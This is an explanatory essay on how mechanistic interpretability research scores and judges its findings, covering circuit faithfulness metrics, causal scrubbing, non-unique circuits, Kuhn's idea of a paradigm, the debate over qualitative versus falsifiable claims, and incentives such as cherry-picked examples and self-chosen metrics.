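The figure of 87% is a ratio of means, and it suggests that the circuit falls slightly short of the model. The mean of ratios was substantially higher, which suggests that the circuit overshoots. Dividing for each prompt before averaging gives great weight to prompts on which the model barely prefers either name. If the model's difference is 0.01 and the circuit's is 1, that prompt alone scores 10,000%. Miller and colleagues found a few prompts with scores in the tens of thousands of percent.

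In 2026, researchers had still not settled on whether to average before or after computing the ratio. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how models represent living things, computes a ratio for each pair of prompts and then averages the ratios. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) average first and then compute the ratio.

Neither calculation shows how much scores vary between prompts. For the indirect object circuit, scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, even with a fixed procedure. A circuit can therefore match the model on average, with a score close to 100%, while scoring far above or below that on many individual prompts. Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average.

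They found similar problems in two other circuits. One helps Pythia 2.8B recall which of three sports an athlete plays. When they ablated the whole model with average activations, it named the right sport about 33% of the time, as random guessing would. With resampled activations it was right 0% of the time, because those activations came from prompts about athletes in other sports and steered the model towards a wrong answer. So even the score for having no circuit at all depended on the replacement value. The low scores don't refute the researchers who found this circuit, since they wanted to locate where the model recalls the fact, not to find every part involved.

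The list of six choices leaves out whether the rest of the network is allowed to react to an ablation, a question Vaidyanathan and colleagues raise. When they ablated groups of heads in GPT-2 small and let later parts respond, the backup heads seemed more important than the main name-copying heads, with effects of 0.74 and 0.14 respectively. When they held selected later parts at their original values to prevent them from compensating, the order reversed, with effects of 0.60 for the backup heads and 1.16 for the main ones.

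### Causal scrubbing

The best-known early attempt at a general test was *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from Redwood Research, where the indirect object circuit was discovered. The paper criticised the field's reliance on ad hoc methods. To judge a result, a reader had to understand both the explanation and the behaviour in depth and then use personal judgement. Its goal was a procedure that could take almost any precise hypothesis about a network and return one number.

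Causal scrubbing replaces activations in every way that should make no difference if the hypothesis is true. Suppose a network reads three numbers. According to the hypothesis, part A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, part B checks whether the second is, the network answers yes if either check succeeds, and part C is irrelevant. The inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) both begin with a number greater than 3, so if the hypothesis is right, A's activation on one input can replace its activation on the other. C's activation can come from any input. The procedure makes all such swaps at once, working backwards from the output to the input, and then measures how well the network performs. A score of 100% means the network does as well as before, and 0% means it does as badly as if someone had shuffled the correct answers.

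Redwood Research applied the test to a small transformer that checks whether brackets are balanced. Two versions of a hypothesis about three of its heads, each with details of how some of the heads worked, recovered 88% and 84% of the model's performance. A version that combined these details recovered 72%. The researchers also tested a common account of induction, in which a model that has read "A B" earlier in a text predicts "B" when it next reads "A". This account recovered only 35%, and a revised version that let information flow along additional routes recovered 86%.

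The results for brackets show that causal scrubbing scores are comparable only between hypotheses that are about equally specific, and nobody had a measure of specificity. A more specific hypothesis permits more swaps, so it tends to score lower. A hypothesis that every detail of every input matters would score 100% without explaining anything, because it permits no swaps.

The test also cannot distinguish two properties that always occur together in the data, so a hypothesis may pass even if it labels a detector for one as a detector for the other. A hypothesis can pass even if it ignores parts that suppress the answer. In the worst case, the computation grows exponentially with the size of the hypothesis. Miller and colleagues left path-by-path tests like this one out of their experiments because they are often impractical.

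Few researchers adopted causal scrubbing, although some used it on very small models. Buck Shlegeris, one of its authors, later wrote that it was still the most reasonable measure of how much an explanation covers, but that it had mainly produced negative results, including mediocre ones for the indirect object circuit. A researcher commenting on the project a few months after publication wrote that they had thought they knew how to interpret a score of 20% or 50%, but had come to think, "I don't really know what those numbers mean". They suggested checking whether an explanation helps with a practical task, such as finding inputs that fool the model.

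*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* later applied the same statistical tests to six published circuits from different papers, which shows that a common procedure was possible. The tests check whether each circuit preserves the model's behaviour, confines it to a small part of the model and contains nothing unnecessary.

### A fault, or different questions?

Redwood Research disagrees with Miller and colleagues about whether there is a best way to ablate. Redwood's researchers argued for resampling, which they said keeps an activation's usual properties and removes only its connection to the current input. They said that replacing the activation with zero or an average produces a slightly different model, which may behave unpredictably.

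Miller and colleagues think the choice of replacement value depends on what a researcher wants to know. If the value is zero, the circuit must include whatever makes GPT-2 predict that a name comes next. An average over sentences of the same form preserves that information, so the circuit only has to pick the right name. Both requirements are reasonable. In their words, "The task cannot be separated from the ablation methodology." They came to the same view after studying tiny artificial transformers whose workings they knew in advance.

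This explains some of the variation, but not all of it. Choosing between ablating with zeros and ablating with an average changes the question, but changing the number of sentences in the average does not, because researchers have no particular interest in how a circuit performs with an average over seven sentences. Some procedures also fit a claim better than others. Miller and colleagues say that researchers who describe a circuit as a set of edges should ablate edges, and that those who specify token positions should use them in the test. By that standard, the original test of the indirect object circuit did not quite match the claim about that circuit.

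Scores for different questions are hard to compare, even when both questions are legitimate. Researchers could have agreed on a few standard procedures and reported a score for each. As with saliency maps, the lack of ground truth did not prevent this, but it left unclear what an agreed score would have meant. The simpler indirect object circuit came closer to the model's performance even though it left out heads that the model uses, so even a standard faithfulness score could have risen without any gain in understanding.

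### Several circuits for one behaviour

Even a perfect score may not single out one circuit. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks so small that they could test every possible circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1 and otherwise 0. They ran each possible circuit on its own and found 85 that made no errors. On average, each circuit's neurons could be read as logic gates, such as AND and OR, in about 536 consistent ways.

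They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two different algorithms for XOR and searching for neurons that could correspond to the steps of each. They counted a match as perfect if changing the neurons always had the same effect as changing the corresponding step. Both algorithms matched the network perfectly, in 159 ways altogether.

The number of explanations grew with the size of the network. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to about 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the number of interpretations. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

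These counts exaggerate the disagreement somewhat, because they treat two explanations as incompatible even if they differ only in where they locate the same algorithm. The networks are also tiny. Méloux and colleagues allow that large language models may be different, but think anyone who expects the problem to disappear should show why. They also suggest that an engineer who wants to predict or control a model may be satisfied with any explanation that works. Physicists, for example, have two formulations of classical mechanics that give identical predictions. But someone who wants to know how the network computes its answer needs a way to choose between explanations, and preferring the smallest circuit did not narrow them to one.

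There is similar evidence from language models. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested five Pythia models on copying sequences. After reading "A B C D" and later "A B C", a model should predict "D". They used a discovery program to find circuits for common and rare tokens, running each search three times, and obtained 75 circuits. The circuits contained different edges, even when the searches used equally common tokens. But a circuit found with one kind of token generally worked for the others, and in every model except the smallest, the edges shared by most of the circuits were enough for at least 99% of the performance. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers that used two separate mechanisms, and the tests distinguished the two mechanisms.

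If many circuits work equally well, overlap with a published circuit is a poor measure of whether a new one is right. Bayat Makou and colleagues also found that choosing nodes over edges, which keeps every outgoing connection of a circuit's parts instead of only the edges the program selected, raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. Miller and colleagues had found the opposite for the indirect object circuit, which scored higher with edges than with nodes. The tasks and metrics differ, but the two results suggest that no simple correction will convert one kind of score into the other.

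A single circuit can also combine several mechanisms. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, mixed addition problems with questions about which object is in which box, and had a program find one circuit for both. This circuit scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box questions, where 1 means that a circuit matches the model. A circuit found for addition alone also scored 0.92 on addition, but −0.17 on the box questions. The two tasks therefore seem to use different mechanisms, which could not be seen from the mixed circuit's high scores.

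The same may be true within one task. Rai and colleagues made variants of the indirect object sentences, such as ones with three people instead of two, and found a circuit for each variant. The two circuits worked on each other's sentences in only 3 of 21 comparisons. A score for "the" indirect object circuit therefore depends on which sentences researchers include.

### Proposals for common scores

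By 2026 several groups had proposed scores with a fixed range. *MechRL* (2026), which trains a program to remove edges from GPT-2 small, uses a score based on the KL divergence. The score is 1 if the circuit's predictions match the model's exactly and 0 if they are as far off as those of an empty circuit. KL divergence is never negative, so a circuit cannot score above 1 by preferring the right answer too strongly. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) proposes measuring how often the circuit chooses the same answer as the model, including when the model is wrong. A circuit that always gave the correct answer would have perfect accuracy but would be a poor explanation of a model that makes mistakes.

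Vaidyanathan and colleagues cap scores at 1 and combine the results for circuits of different sizes, giving more weight to small ones. They use two series of circuits from one model to show how much the choice of summary matters. The first series reproduces much of the model's behaviour even with very few heads. The second reproduces none of it until the circuit includes about 1% of the candidate parts, and then overshoots. Two summaries from the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a shared set of tests, score the second series higher, by 1.01 to 0.94 and by 0.95 to 0.94. The new summary scores the first series higher, by 0.76 to 0.59. A drawback of the cap is that a circuit that overshoots by a large amount gets the same credit as one that matches the model.

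Two more measures score a circuit by the effect of removing it. The first is the loss of performance on the intended task, and the second subtracts the average damage to other tasks from that loss. In the language model Qwen3-1.7B, one popular discovery method was among the best at disrupting the intended task in four of five cases. In three of the five, however, the damage to other tasks was greater, which suggests that the method had picked out parts the model uses for many purposes.

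Other researchers prefer to standardise the procedure rather than look for a single number. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) observe in *CircuitKIT* that scores from different papers are not comparable because each paper's software has its own ablation method built in. Their library runs 13 discovery methods and applies the same six checks to the resulting circuits. Barez and colleagues propose a framework for evaluating mechanistic interpretability as a whole along five dimensions.

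New papers still define faithfulness in their own ways. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) divides the logit of the correct answer by the highest logit of any token. It sets the zero point by ablating all the model's heads and neurons, but leaves the heads and the early layers intact when it tests a circuit. A circuit with no neurons could therefore score above zero, whereas an empty circuit in *MechRL* scores zero by definition.

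## A field without a shared paradigm: the case for qualitative results and the replies

Researchers who agree that circuits are worth finding still score them in different ways. In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah and colleagues suggested that disagreements like this arose because interpretability was too young to have a paradigm, meaning a shared body of work that teaches researchers what to study and what counts as a good result. The idea comes from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn. Researchers have since used it to explain the lack of common measures and to argue against rushing to adopt them.

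### Kuhn's account of young sciences

In *The Route to Normal Science*, a chapter of *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Kuhn defines a paradigm as an achievement impressive enough to draw scientists away from rival approaches and open-ended enough to leave them plenty of problems to solve. Newton's *Opticks* was one. People who learn their subject from the same achievement accept the same rules and standards, and Kuhn calls their research "normal science".

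Before Newton, students of light belonged to competing schools. Some thought light consisted of particles given off by objects, some that it was a change in the medium between the object and the eye, and some that the eye sent something out. Each school concentrated on the phenomena it could explain best. No author could take common beliefs for granted, so each started again from the foundations and chose experiments fairly freely.

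The study of electricity was in a similar state in the early eighteenth century. One group treated attraction as fundamental and dismissed repulsion as a mechanical rebound. Another thought of electricity as a fluid that runs through conductors, and had trouble explaining attraction and repulsion. Early accounts almost never mention that chaff drawn to a rubbed glass rod bounces off again, because the bounce seemed mechanical rather than electrical. Benjamin Franklin's theory then explained nearly all the known effects, including those of the Leyden jar, which stores electric charge. Electricians stopped debating fundamentals and built special equipment to study fewer phenomena in detail.

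Kuhn thought that useful measurement usually comes late in this process. In a 1961 paper, which Andrich (1998) quotes in *Theory precedes measurement*, he wrote that scientists often cannot get numbers that compare well with theory until they know which numbers to expect. He valued measurement mainly because it exposes anomalies, results that conflict with a theory's predictions, and it cannot do that before there is a theory.

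### Interpretability as a natural science

Olah and colleagues found Kuhn's description of such fields "eerily reminiscent" of interpretability, a comparison they got from Tom McGrath of DeepMind. Researchers did not agree on what to study, which methods to use or how to judge the results. The essay quotes the deep learning researcher Ian Goodfellow: "For interpretability, I don't think we even have the right definitions."

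Researchers had no standards of their own, so they borrowed them from neighbouring fields. Those trained in deep learning wanted a benchmark for how effective a method is, while those trained in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers, wanted to test methods on users. Olah and colleagues thought that such standards tend to measure whether a method is useful, and they proposed judging whether a statement about a network is true, as natural science does. Researchers would study a network much as biologists study an organism, making claims that an experiment could refute.

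They suspected that few people worked this way because it is very hard to say anything reliably true about a whole network. Circuits are small enough to avoid the problem. Someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when they edit its weights. But a true statement about one circuit covers very little of what the network does.

Their fullest example is a family of neurons in InceptionV1 that they call curve detectors, each of which responds to curves at a particular angle. They gave seven arguments for this description:

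1. Images synthesised to activate the neurons show curves.
2. The photographs that activate them most also show curves, at the expected angle.
3. Artificial images of curves activate them only near that angle, and straight lines and sharp corners have little effect.
4. As the researchers rotated a photograph, one neuron's activation faded and the next one's rose, and together the neurons covered the full circle.
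5. The weights leading into the neurons describe a way of assembling a curve from shorter pieces.
6. The neurons that use their output detect circles, spirals and other curved shapes.
7. When the researchers set the weights by hand according to their own account, the resulting neurons behaved much like the real ones.

Olah and colleagues acknowledged that the neurons might occasionally respond to something else, but thought the evidence met the standards of neuroscience. None of the seven arguments requires a score that another paper could reuse. Researchers can use such arguments to show that a claim is true without saying how much it adds to their understanding of the network.

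### The defence of qualitative results

Four years later, Olah and Jermyn defended qualitative work more generally in *Reflections on Qualitative Research* (March 2024), a short note from Anthropic. They argue that new sciences begin with qualitative discoveries and become quantitative as they mature. For example, biologists had to discover cells before doctors could count white blood cells.

They first argue that summary numbers can hide differences in the data. Anscombe's quartet, a well-known example in statistics, consists of four small sets of points with the same means, standard deviations and correlation. On a graph, one set is a loose cloud around a line, another is a smooth curve, the third is a straight line with one stray point, and the fourth is a vertical column with one stray point. Average circuit scores similarly hide how much results vary between prompts.

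Olah and Jermyn think physicists can rely on summary numbers because they have few hypotheses left to choose between. A gravitational-wave experiment can test general relativity against one rival theory, and it is often fairly easy to find a quantity for which two theories predict different values. In a young field, the right hypothesis may not have occurred to anyone. A physicist comparing explanations of the Sun's energy in the 1800s would have missed nuclear physics, however good the measurements. A single number can help choose between two known theories, but it contains too little information to suggest a new one.

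The next premise is that careful measurement does not help if the metric fails to track the property of interest. Some papers define a metric, claim that it corresponds to an interesting property, and then measure it very carefully, with error bars. Olah and Jermyn compare this to "cargo-cult science", Richard Feynman's term for work that copies the outward form of research.

They give an example from their own team's work on dictionary learning, the technique behind sparse autoencoders, which keeps all but a few of the learned units inactive at any time. The team tried a new way of doing this, based on the mathematical function tanh, and the summary statistics looked very promising. The researchers realised that the statistics were misleading only when they examined what the individual units responded to.

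Without statistics, researchers need another way to tell real patterns from chance ones. Olah and Jermyn propose looking for a "signal of structure", a pattern so detailed that neither noise nor the instrument could have produced it. For example, the cells Robert Hooke drew in the seventeenth century were too regular to be noise and too complex to be a flaw in his microscope. His drawings would be just as convincing if he had first looked at hundreds of dull specimens and left them out. Olah and Jermyn say that the weights between curve detectors also clearly have structure, though people may argue about what it means.

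Olah and Jermyn concede that this reasoning does not work for certain saliency maps, which can look highly structured mostly because they reproduce the structure of the photograph. When a pattern depends on both a network and its input, its structure could come from either, and researchers need a further argument or experiment to find out which. Olah and Jermyn also admit that it is "exceedingly easy to fool oneself" with qualitative research, and they do not object to numbers where researchers have good reason to trust them.

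### The case for falsifiable and quantified claims

Leavitt and Morcos had drawn nearly the opposite lesson in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, published seven months after *Zoom In*. They agree that understanding starts with intuition, but point out that intuition is unreliable for systems with thousands of dimensions. For example, most points drawn from a bell curve in one dimension land near the centre, but in thousands of dimensions nearly all of them lie in a thin shell far from the centre. Pictures can make such mistakes harder to notice, because a vivid image makes people feel they understand the network whether or not the image is accurate.

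They therefore want researchers to verify a method before using it to explain anything. For saliency maps, they cite two requirements from earlier work. If two pictures differ in one feature and the network's predictions for them differ, the map should mark that feature. If two networks always give the same outputs, their maps should be the same. Many methods failed these tests. The second requirement makes sense for explanations of outputs, but it would be wrong for circuits, since two networks can compute the same outputs in different ways.

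Verification usually depends on numbers. Nobody can look at enough pictures to cover all the networks, inputs and settings that matter. Visual inspection also allows researchers to pick flattering examples, perhaps without meaning to, and to see what they expect. Leavitt and Morcos accept that some methods cannot be quantified, but warn that an unquantifiable hypothesis may also be impossible to refute. They want methods that are meant to help people to be tested in experiments with people. In one such experiment, saliency maps did not help participants predict how a network would answer questions about pictures. In another, the maps helped only a little.

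To show what a better hypothesis looks like, they rewrote one about feature-selective neurons, those that respond mainly to one feature, such as curves:

| Strength | Hypothesis | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Very weak | Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of how networks function. | "Foundation" is too vague for any result to refute the claim. |
| Weak | If feature selectivity is important, researchers should find feature-selective neurons. | Researchers could refute it, but finding such neurons would not show that the network relies on them. It also sets no baseline for how many to expect by chance. |
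| Average | If selectivity is necessary for the best accuracy, ablating single selective neurons should lower accuracy. | It makes a causal claim and names an experiment that could refute it. |
| Strong | Ablating curve-selective neurons should lower accuracy on round objects, in proportion to their selectivity. If the network relies more on combinations of neurons, ablating those should do more damage. | It predicts how the size of the effect should vary and tests two explanations against each other. |

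### Each side's best example

The curve detectors do fairly well by Leavitt and Morcos's standards, because the tests with rotated photographs and hand-set weights could have failed. But the essay says only that the handmade neurons "significantly mimic" the originals, and leaves the details to later articles. Without a number, a second group with a different account of the same neurons could not have said which was better. The essay also does not test whether the network needs curve detectors to classify pictures. Leavitt and Morcos use curves in their strongest hypothesis, and the experiment they describe would have tested this.

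Their best example is the randomisation test for saliency maps, where most of the conclusions came from two simple tools, random weights and a rank correlation. Olah and Jermyn's principle also leads to a sensible answer here, that the structure in a map might come from the photograph. But it took an experiment to find out which methods had this problem, and researchers had been publishing such maps for about five years before anyone ran it.

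The numbers alone were not enough either. For integrated gradients, two correlations conflicted, and researchers had to look at the maps to understand why.

The two positions are therefore closer than they appear. A signal of structure shows that something exists, which is the second-lowest level in Leavitt and Morcos's table, and Olah and Jermyn do not claim that it shows more. The misleading statistics in their dictionary-learning study are an example of what Leavitt and Morcos call under-verification, since nobody had checked that the statistics tracked what the researchers cared about.

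Researchers still disagree about how much they can learn by inspection. Olah and Jermyn's principle has no agreed threshold for how much structure is enough, and it works best on patterns that are obvious once someone notices them. It can also mislead when the structure is real but comes partly from the data. For example, annotators found clear patterns in BERT's top-activating sentences, but the patterns changed when the sentences came from a different dataset.

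The defence of qualitative research gives a good reason to publish a gallery without a score, but no reason for papers that do report scores to compute them differently. It also dates from 2024, so it isn't evidence of why researchers chose galleries ten years earlier.

### Does "pre-paradigmatic" explain anything?

A pre-paradigmatic field is by definition one without agreed standards of evidence, so it is nearly circular to say that interpretability lacked common measures because it was pre-paradigmatic. The label explains something only if the rest of Kuhn's account also fits the field.

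Interpretability partly fit the description of a field without a shared paradigm. It had schools that concentrated on different phenomena, and authors often built their own foundations. Wang and colleagues, for example, devised three criteria for judging their circuit.

Kuhn's account fits other facts less well. It implies that researchers within a school should share standards, but no two of the seven circuit papers that Miller and colleagues compared used the same test, even though the papers shared a subject and a basic method. A field can also measure progress without a theory, as image classification did with ImageNet.

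Lee Sharkey, an interpretability researcher, rejects the label in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (2025). Sharkey argues that mechanistic interpretability took almost all its concepts, methods and standards from computational neuroscience and from connectionism, an older approach that models the mind as a network of simple units. By 1959, neuroscientists were recording which images activate a neuron. They also disable parts of a brain by cooling them, much as interpretability researchers ablate parts of a network. In both fields, a researcher can make a respectable contribution by showing that one neuron responds to something interesting. In 2005 neuroscientists reported a neuron that responds to the actress Jennifer Aniston, and in 2021 interpretability researchers reported one for Donald Trump.

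According to Sharkey, this standard suited the years from about 2012 to 2021, when many people doubted that networks had any understandable structure. It may also help explain the lack of measures, since researchers had little need for a score if a convincing demonstration was enough for a good paper. They could use the standard to decide whether a structure exists, but not to measure how much of a network they had explained.

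Sharkey admits that the answer depends on one's point of view, and that the label may well fit if one sees the field as a branch of machine learning. Kuhn himself called his division into periods before and after a paradigm much too schematic, because each competing school has something much like its own paradigm.

### Separate communities

*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) describes a split between research communities that resembles Kuhn's schools. Around 2020, machine learning research focused mostly on image classification, and its interpretability work mostly on saliency maps. Language processing researchers had their own interpretability community, with a popular workshop from 2018 and a track at their main conference from 2020. They borrowed some saliency methods but mainly studied what linguistic information a network's activations contain, often with probes.

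Researchers also argued early about how to test such claims. By 2019, critics had shown that many probes seemed to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones. Researchers responded with better baselines and measures of how complex a probe had to be.

The circuits group began in computer vision. Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish circuits from saliency maps, which many people had begun to distrust. In 2021 the group turned to language models. It attracted people from outside language processing, and sometimes from outside machine learning, who often worried that advanced AI might threaten humanity's survival. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their work on blogs, forums and chat servers or at invitation-only workshops. Some argued against publishing at all because they feared it would speed up dangerous AI. Many language-processing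 researchers did not know this community existed.

When mechanistic interpretability papers began to appear at academic conferences, language-processing researchers complained that the papers presented old methods as new. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of the 2018 workshop, wrote that one paper had failed to engage with about five years of work, including direct precedents and improved baselines. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey, records the mechanistic researchers' reply that detailed accounts of mechanisms gave deeper insight into how models behave.

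The communities were hard to tell apart by method. Neel Nanda, a leading researcher in the circuits community, wrote in a popular 2022 guide that mechanistic interpretability "feels distinct" in its culture and taste. Nanda classed activation patching, which replaces activations to see what changes, as mechanistic, but did not class the paper credited with the technique as mechanistic.

This separation probably delayed common standards. Language-processing researchers knew by 2019 that probes need random baselines, yet *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* was still recommending them in 2025, and Barez and colleagues found in 2026 that much circuit research lacked comparisons with random activations. Saphra and Wiegreffe base their account of the clash partly on social media posts and assign papers to a community by the lead authors' backgrounds, so they may exaggerate the divide. The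 split also cannot be the whole explanation, because saliency-map researchers went to the same conferences and still could not agree on a metric.

### Scientific standards in 2025 and 2026

By 2025, at least one definition of the field required explanations to be falsifiable. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, count an explanation as mechanistic only if it makes testable predictions, concerns the network rather than the software around it, refers to things that exist inside the network, and traces causes step by step. Like Olah, they regard interpretability as a natural science, though a strange one because it studies human-made mathematical objects. Its observations are exact and its experiments perfectly repeatable, so the difficulty of measuring understanding does not come from poor instruments.

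They also distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's activations at each layer. But like Lipton, they do not expect one score to suit every purpose. They argue that even the choice of a metric for an explanation's precision depends on what people want to do with the explanation.

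In a companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), they ask how to choose between explanations that both seem valid. The problem has come up in practice: two groups studied the same algorithmic task and gave accounts of the same model that contradict each other. Ayonrinde and Jaburi collect desirable properties of explanations from the philosophy of science, including five from Kuhn, and give most of them a formula. Two of Kuhn's are:

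accuracy = P(data used to build the explanation | explanation)

fruitfulness = P(data seen only later | explanation)

Accuracy and fruitfulness are both the probability of the data if the explanation is true, but accuracy concerns the data used to form the explanation, while fruitfulness concerns new data. For one BERT neuron, the Quora sentences that activated it most asked about the meaning of songs. The label "questions about songs" would be accurate for those sentences but not fruitful, because it fails on sentences from Wikipedia.

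Simplicity, another of Kuhn's five criteria, is harder to define. Researchers can count the parts of an explanation, count the bits needed to write it down, or measure the length of the shortest program that produces it, and these measures may rank explanations differently. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider it an open question which measure is right. Some of the properties in their framework also conflict with one another, so it does not produce a single score.

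The method they find most promising, compact proofs, turns an explanation into a proof that a network reaches at least a certain accuracy. Suppose a network names the largest of four whole numbers between 1 and 100. Running it on all 100 million possible inputs would establish its exact accuracy, but would require no understanding of how it works. If a researcher has worked out that the network compares numbers in pairs, checking the 10,000 possible pairs might be enough to prove that it is right at least 90% of the time, even if the true figure is 99%. A better explanation would raise the guaranteed accuracy or shorten the proof, and both can be measured regardless of whether people find the explanation convincing. But nobody yet knows how to get informative guarantees for much larger models.

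Ayonrinde and Jaburi graded clustering, sparse autoencoders, circuits and compact proofs on their list of properties. Circuits did well on causal explanation but poorly on unification, because researchers usually study each circuit separately and have few general laws about which circuits to expect. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare listing all of a model's features to naming every beetle in an ecosystem without learning how beetles evolved or how they interact.

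They treat success on practical tasks as one kind of fruitfulness. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a forum post, objects to making such success the main test. Interpretability methods then have to compete with simpler methods that ignore the network's internals, and the research that survives is whatever did well on the metric, which may not be what produced understanding.

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, want interpretability to help evaluate AI models, alongside benchmarks that measure only outputs. They say its claims must be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive to serve this purpose. Their example is a translation model that assumes a doctor is male. If every doctor in the data is a man, researchers cannot tell a neuron that activates for "doctor" from one that activates for "male". The first would suggest a bias about professions,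 but the second might not. Researchers have to test the neuron on new kinds of sentences to find out which it is.

They graded four families of methods:

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention | No | No | No |
| Probing | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

Concept bottleneck models first predict concepts that experts have labelled, such as signs of arthritis in an X-ray, and then base their answer on those concepts. An expert can correct a wrong concept and see whether the answer improves, which makes the explanation testable. Sparse autoencoders fail on reproducibility because the units they find depend on the training data. For example, a unit associated with refusing requests, found using chat-formatted text, did not carry over to ordinary web text.

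Lee and colleagues think that causal and mechanistic research comes closer to Leavitt and Morcos's standard than earlier work did, with hypotheses that range from weakly to moderately falsifiable. Their table records judgements rather than counting papers, and five of its twelve entries are "maybe". It grades methods, although falsifiability is a property of claims, and the same probe can support a precise prediction in one paper and a vague story in another. The table also has no column for how much of a network a method explains, so two methods that met all three standards could differ greatly in how much understanding they provide.

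## Incentives: which results authors were rewarded for

Researchers who follow Leavitt and Morcos's advice and run a test that could refute their claim may end up with nothing to publish. Several critics argue that interpretability researchers had little to gain from taking that risk. Their argument has three parts:

1. Vivid examples attract attention whether or not they are typical, so authors look for vivid ones.
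2. Authors who choose their own metric can choose one that favours their method.
3. Researchers earn little credit for replicating a result or running a rival's test, so few do either.

A reward for vivid examples would help explain why many papers had no numbers. Other papers had numbers that could not be compared, which self-chosen metrics and a lack of replication would help explain. Critics have to show both that researchers behaved in these ways and that rewards were the reason, and they have much better evidence of the behaviour.

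### Vivid examples

In *Toward Transparent AI* (2022), Räuker, Ho and colleagues reviewed more than 300 works on the inner parts of neural networks and called cherry-picking "harmful and pervasive". They say many authors showed a single very successful application of their method, often on a toy model, because networks are hard to interpret. They cite a dozen works in which a method did well on only a fraction of the examples.

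Readers who see only the successes will overrate a method. Räuker and colleagues also argue that a field that judges methods by their best cases will, over time, favour methods that explain only simple things, because some computations in a network are probably easier for people to understand than others. A method that assigns each concept to one neuron is less general than one that allows combinations of neurons, but it can still produce an excellent example. They recommend testing methods on neurons or tasks chosen at random or for their difficulty, and stating plainly when a method works only in some cases.

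"Pervasive" is Räuker and colleagues' judgement from wide reading, as they did not count how many papers had picked their examples. The closest thing to a count is Zhou and colleagues' review of genomics papers, most of which showed only a few successes. In neuron studies, the synthesised images at the top of *Feature Visualization* are easy to recognise. OpenAI later put such images online for many more neurons, and one of the survey's authors, who often worked with them, found typical ones much harder to read.

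Authors can select examples without meaning to deceive. Leavitt and Morcos connect the problem to "researcher degrees of freedom", a term from psychology for the many choices researchers make while collecting and analysing data. Someone who looks through a thousand neurons and prints the six clearest may sincerely believe these are the ones the method worked for.

A vivid story can have the same effect as a vivid picture. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) complain that papers often present speculation as explanation. Their main example is the paper that introduced batch normalization. It attributed the technique's success to a reduction in "internal covariate shift", a change in the distribution of a network's activations during training, but never said how to measure that change. A later paper repeated the explanation as well known, although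 some research suggested it was wrong. Lipton and Steinhardt found the same fault in their own papers. They contrast this practice with the paper on dropout, another training technique, which compared dropout to sexual reproduction but kept the comparison in a section labelled "Motivation".

Lipton and Steinhardt suggest that journalists and investors reward such stories. Journalists like to hear that a program resembles a brain, and Lipton had met investors attracted to start-ups whose research had been in the news. But they label this part of their paper as speculation and admit that it may be hard to tell whether careless papers attracted the investors or the investors encouraged careless papers.

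None of this shows that an author would have lost anything by printing typical examples. A direct test would compare how similar papers were received, some with the best examples and some with random ones, but these critics had no such comparison. Simonyan and colleagues chose their photographs at random in 2013, and other researchers still adopted their method.

### Metrics chosen by the authors

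Wang and Wang write in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) that researchers introduced many metrics as by-products of new explanation methods, to show those methods' advantages. Freiesleben and König similarly complained that benchmarks had become advertising.

A metric may favour its inventors' method because both rest on the same idea. For a classifier whose score is a weighted sum of the pixels, one map could show each pixel's weight, and another could show the weight multiplied by the pixel's value. Only the values in the second map add up to the score (apart from any constant), but Wang and Wang consider the two maps equally important, since the weights show how sensitive the score is to each pixel. Researchers who think importance values should add up will design a method with this property and then a metric that checks for it, which sensitivity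 maps will fail.

Chance also helps anyone who can choose among metrics. Suppose a new method is no better than an old one, and each of five metrics is equally likely to favour either. If the metrics are independent, the probability that the new method wins on at least one is:

1 − (1/2)⁵ = 97%

Real metrics tend to overlap, which lowers the figure. But Tomsett and colleagues found a correlation of 0.00 between two metrics for the same saliency maps, so the assumption of independence is sometimes close to correct.

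Wang and Wang's experiments show how poorly a score can reflect the quality of an explanation. In one experiment, they deleted pixels from ImageNet photographs in order of importance, as Samek and colleagues had done. Deleting pixels in random order lowered the classifier's accuracy faster than following GradCAM's order, so a random map, which ignores the network, scores better than GradCAM's on this metric.

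In another experiment they examined the Pointing Game, a popular metric that counts how often the most important pixel in a map lies on the object. They used a classifier of handwritten digits simple enough for them to read off the correct map exactly. Then they changed the weight of the top-left pixel so that it contributed most to the score of every digit. This raised every digit's score by the same amount, so the classifier gave the same answers as before and its accuracy stayed at 79.51%. The maps were correct before and after the change, but their Pointing Game score fell from 100% to 0%.

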